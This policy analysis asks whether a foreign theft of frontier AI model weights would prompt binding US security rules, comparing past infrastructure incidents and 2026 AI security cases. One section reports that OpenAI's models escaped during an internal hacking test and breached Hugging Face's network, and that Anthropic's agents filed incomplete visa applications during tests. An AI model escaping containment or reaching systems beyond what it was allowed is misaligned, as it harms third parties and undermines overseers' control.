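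Any security mandate will also need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump's June executive order ruled out treating its testing framework as a licensing requirement, so he might veto anything resembling S. 5616's power to block releases. He might accept a security standard more easily, since his cyber strategy promised to secure American AI models. Supporters could present the standard as protection against China and attach it to the annual defence act, which is much harder to veto than a separate AI bill.

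## Whether a major theft of model weights would bring emergency rules

Congress has not yet given any agency the power to set security standards for frontier AI developers in general, but a major theft could quickly make it more willing to do so. Utilities came under their present rules after a blackout and a rifle attack on a substation, and pipeline operators after a ransomware attack. Other serious incidents, including a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks and a ransomware attack that delayed payments across US health care, have not led to new mandates.

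### Five incidents and the rules that followed

| Incident | First binding rule | Time from incident to rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, August 2003 | Enforceable grid standards, June 2007 | 3 years 10 months, including 2 years for the statute | Still in force |
| Metcalf substation attack, April 2013 | Physical security standard, October 2015 | About 2 years 6 months | Still in force |
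| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | TSA directive, May 2021 | 20 days | TSA has renewed it every year |
| Salt Typhoon, first reported September 2024 | Telecoms ruling, January 2025 | Under 4 months from the first reports | Regulator withdrew it in November 2025 |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | None | 10 months to a proposal | Still a proposal at the end of 2025 |

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to Chinese intelligence, broke into at least nine American telecoms companies, collected call records and reached some of the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. It also reportedly targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. In January 2025, four days before Trump took office, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 law, which requires carriers to make wiretaps possible for the police, already obliged them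 to secure their networks. The FCC also proposed that carriers certify every year that they had a cybersecurity plan.

In November 2025, ten months after the ruling, the FCC voted 2–1 under a new chairman to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority said that the ruling was based on a misreading of the law and that carriers had agreed to strengthen their defences voluntarily. The dissenting commissioner replied that voluntary promises would not stop state hackers.

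Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processes insurance claims for much of the American health system. Criminals got in through a remote-access portal that lacked multifactor authentication, the same gap that had let hackers into Colonial Pipeline. Some pharmacies could not process claims, many hospitals and doctors waited weeks for payment, and the breach exposed data on about 190 million people.

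The Department of Health and Human Services already had the power to write security rules under HIPAA. In December 2024 it proposed to require multifactor authentication and encryption across the sector, with limited exceptions, at an estimated cost of about $9 billion in the first year. Hospital and health technology groups asked the new administration to drop the proposal. The department listed May 2026 on its agenda as the target for a final rule, but whether it met that date is unconfirmed.

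### What made a rule last

| Incident | Power already in place? | Harm the public could see? | Few companies? | Capable agency? | Strong opposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not by 2005 |
| Metcalf | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colonial Pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 100 | Partly | Only later |
| Salt Typhoon | Disputed | Little | No | Yes | Yes |
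| Change Healthcare | Yes, with public comment first | Yes | No | Short of staff | Yes |

An agency has standing authority if it already had the power to issue binding orders before the incident. This seems to affect how fast a rule arrives more than whether it lasts. TSA needed only 20 days because Congress had given it an emergency power two decades earlier. After the blackout, Congress first had to pass a law. The health department also had authority, but its normal procedure took long enough for opponents to organise and for voters to elect a different president.

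Visible harm matters less than one might expect. The Metcalf attack caused no major blackout, and FERC ordered a standard only after reporters and senators began asking questions. The attack on Change Healthcare did far more visible damage but led to less regulation. Sustained attention from politicians may matter more, and a dramatic event is only one way to get it.

Organised opposition fits the outcomes best, since both failed efforts met it and the lasting rules mostly didn't. But this explanation is partly circular, because an order that arrives in 20 days gives companies little time to organise, and pipeline operators objected strongly once TSA required specific defences.

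The change of administration may instead explain why the two efforts failed. Biden's appointees launched both in their last weeks in office, and their successors wanted less regulation. But timing cannot explain everything either, because the Coast Guard published its port rule three days before the handover and that rule survived. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so the five cases here can suggest a pattern but can't prove one.

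### How stolen weights would compare

One obstacle to emergency rules after a theft of model weights is that no agency has standing authority to order frontier AI developers as a group to protect their weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's most obvious source of expertise, has no enforcement power. The most favourable condition is the small number of frontier AI developers, since a regulator could meet with all of them at once.

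How developers would respond to emergency rules is harder to predict. Those that have resisted security rules would find it awkward to keep resisting them just after a theft, but they could still argue that one company's failure shouldn't slow the others. The victim might support a mandate so that its rivals had to bear the same costs.

A foreign culprit would make the theft more serious and might lead Republicans who dislike regulation to support emergency rules. Salt Typhoon is a reason not to count on this. The hackers worked for China, the rival that worries Washington most, and reportedly targeted the president's phone, yet his appointees withdrew the security rule adopted in response.

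The public might also never see the harm. A theft would not interrupt any service, and a developer that noticed it might tell only the FBI. If officials classify the investigation, most members of Congress won't know about the theft.

### AI theft cases so far

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a secret model's weights. The closest case was in 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online soon after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Two senators wrote to Meta for an explanation, but no rule followed. Meta published the weights of the next version that July, which suggests it did not regard the leak as a disaster.

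The best-documented theft from a frontier AI developer involved secrets other than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a single machine for training models. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

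A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Ding had founded a company in China and applied to a Chinese government talent programme. But the judge found too little evidence that he knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison.

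In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). This was almost four and a half years after the first upload. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The government punished the thief and his business network, but neither measure required Google or any other developer to improve its security. The case also shows how hard it can be to link a theft to a foreign state, even when prosecutors have identified the thief and have his files. Officials would need enough evidence to persuade a sceptical White House, and perhaps a court, before issuing an emergency order, though not proof beyond reasonable doubt.

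Detection can also be quick. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone put it there. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, and the Justice Department announced the charge on 13 October. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the theft of such technology "a serious threat to our national security", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Prosecutors have not said why the engineer wanted the recordings, and he has not been convicted.

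Rumours are harder to act on. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* mentions that a former AI researcher claimed, without giving evidence, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer may also dispute how serious a breach was. In October a security start-up called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Cathedral read meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said that nobody had reached its weights, that it had told federal officials, and that Cathedral was exaggerating the implications for national security. Both companies had an interest in how serious the breach appeared, Cathedral because it sells cybersecurity to the government.

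Alex Stamos, an outside expert, reviewed the findings for the Post and said that Cathedral had "found something big". He could review them because Cathedral wanted people to know what it had done. A foreign intelligence service would not leave a report like Cathedral's, so after a real theft the public would depend largely on what the developer and the government chose to release.

The closest case to a confirmed theft of weights in 2026 was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. The company discovered one breach on 6 October and suffered another later that month through a cloud provider. In November it said the intruders had reached some customers' incomplete model weights, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) similarly describes "partially created"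 models.

About five weeks passed between discovery and disclosure because Fireworks had at first detected no access to customers' models or datasets. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that investigators blamed the first breach on a financially motivated criminal group. The incident shows that thieves can also reach weights through the companies that host models, but it offers little evidence of how Washington would respond if a foreign state stole a leading model.

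### The summer of 2026 as a partial test

The incidents that did alarm Washington in 2026 involved developers' own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for much of the industry, disclosed that an autonomous system of agents had broken into part of its network and reached some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

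Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. The models had escaped onto the open internet through an unknown software flaw while trying to solve an internal hacking test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The episode resembles a weight theft in that it was a serious security failure at one of a few companies, and most people noticed no interruption in service. It differs in that there was no foreign culprit and OpenAI admitted what had happened. It is therefore a reasonable test of whether alarm about AI security produces binding rules, but not of how officials would react to a hostile state.

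The first response came from Congress, where Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, so it might not apply to the breach that prompted it, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Writing the bill within two days showed that members of Congress were paying attention, but left little time to check what the text covers.

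In September, 20 organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, citing the summer's incidents in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The White House preferred voluntary commitments. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing of the industry accord on 29 September.

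The accord responds to the summer's events. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that its internal controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. That aim is different from protecting the models themselves against theft. An executive order on AI that Trump signed the same day changed the government's terminology and put no obligations on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

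The administration's position then shifted slightly. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes considering whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches. On 17 October Clayton said the group was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

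Clayton also described how officials had handled a smaller incident, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He said officials had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations repair their systems. Officials can evidently influence a developer informally, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may well obey, but without a mandate another developer could refuse.

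More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, no federal agency appears to have issued a binding security order to AI developers because of these incidents. The Commerce Department's export letter to Anthropic came a month before the Hugging Face breach and dealt with who could use two models. The summer's events therefore support the more pessimistic reading of the five earlier cases, that an incident which draws attention leads only to bills and promises if no agency already has the legal power to act.

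### The first day

If hackers working for a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier AI developer's best unreleased model, no existing rule would require the developer to tell the public on the day it discovered the theft. California's law requires a report on stolen weights only if someone has died or been injured. A Pentagon contractor would have 72 hours to report the theft if the hackers had affected the systems its contract covers. Under a 2023 securities rule, a publicly traded company would have four business days to disclose the theft after deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can delay that disclosure to protect national security.

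A developer whose model weights were stolen would probably call the FBI. The FBI could investigate, seek warrants and seize servers within reach of American courts, but it could not dictate how the developer protects its remaining models.

The Commerce Department could send an export letter within hours, as it did in June 2026, but the thief would still have a copy. The letter could make matters worse if it stopped legitimate customers from using the model to find and fix software flaws.

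Officials would also want to know how dangerous the stolen model was. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already examined what frontier models can do without their safeguards, as Hoefer notes, so it might be able to estimate what the thief had gained. But there is no published standard for which test results should lead to which restrictions.

### The first month

The first binding security orders after a theft would probably go to organizations that might be attacked with the stolen model. CISA can issue emergency directives telling civilian federal agencies to repair particular flaws or disconnect vulnerable equipment. TSA could order pipeline operators and railroads to prepare for such attacks. If the president declared a grid security emergency, the energy secretary could give orders to utilities. These orders would limit the damage but would not make other developers' weights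 harder to steal.

The Commerce Department could impose rules on developers faster than any other part of the federal government. It could put model weights back on the export control list without public comment and attach security conditions to licences for foreign employees. The president could use emergency economic powers to freeze the assets of anyone who bought or used the stolen weights. The Pentagon could renegotiate its AI contracts, but only developers that wanted to keep its business would have to agree.

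New York could also issue emergency rules. Its financial regulator will have authority over frontier AI developers from January 2027, and state agencies can adopt emergency rules that take effect immediately and last up to 90 days. The regulator could use this power to require minimum security controls before any federal agency acts. A developer would probably challenge the rule in court and might win.

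The White House would probably summon the developers and announce new commitments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new group of House members, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to act as a rapid-response body that investigates such incidents and advises Congress. The caucus cannot order anyone to do anything.

### The first year

Only Congress could give an agency clear and lasting authority over every frontier AI developer. It can act quickly after a large enough shock, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A theft of model weights would not be such a shock by itself, and the 2003 blackout is probably a better guide to how quickly Congress would respond.

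The annual defence act gives Congress a chance to legislate within the year. The simplest text would give an agency an emergency power like TSA's. Congress could also write a few basic controls into the statute, so that developers would not have to wait long for the first standard.

Lawsuits would proceed in the meantime, and customers or investors might claim that the developer had been careless. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed them. A judge might therefore treat the September accord as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. A large damages award would encourage other developers to spend more on security, but it would probably come well after the first year.

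### An estimate, and what would change it

If a foreign state's theft of a leading model became public, the chance of some binding federal action within a month looks better than even, because sanctions and export letters are easy to issue. A general requirement that frontier AI developers protect their weights is much less likely, perhaps one in five within a year. If the theft stayed secret, the chance would be very small.

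These figures are judgements, and the five earlier cases support them only loosely. Two of those cases produced a binding rule within a year, and in both the agency had, or claimed, a power that no agency has over AI developers. Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 and Trump's promise to secure American AI models are reasons for a higher number.

The Super Intelligence Force's report, due around the start of February 2027, should help show whether Trump would accept any legal duty on developers. A mandatory reporting law would raise the estimated chance of emergency rules, because it would make a theft harder to hide. A finished Pentagon framework would also raise it, since Congress could then adopt a written standard instead of asking for one. Giving an agency emergency powers before any theft would raise it most, because the case would then resemble Colonial Pipeline much more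 closely.

The chance of emergency rules would also depend on what happened after the theft. If investigators traced an attack on American hospitals to a stolen model, the harm would be visible and a mandate would be much harder to oppose. If Chinese companies released a model just as capable a few months later, many people would conclude that the theft had made little difference. The strongest evidence for a lower estimate would be a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights that led only to hearings and new pledges.
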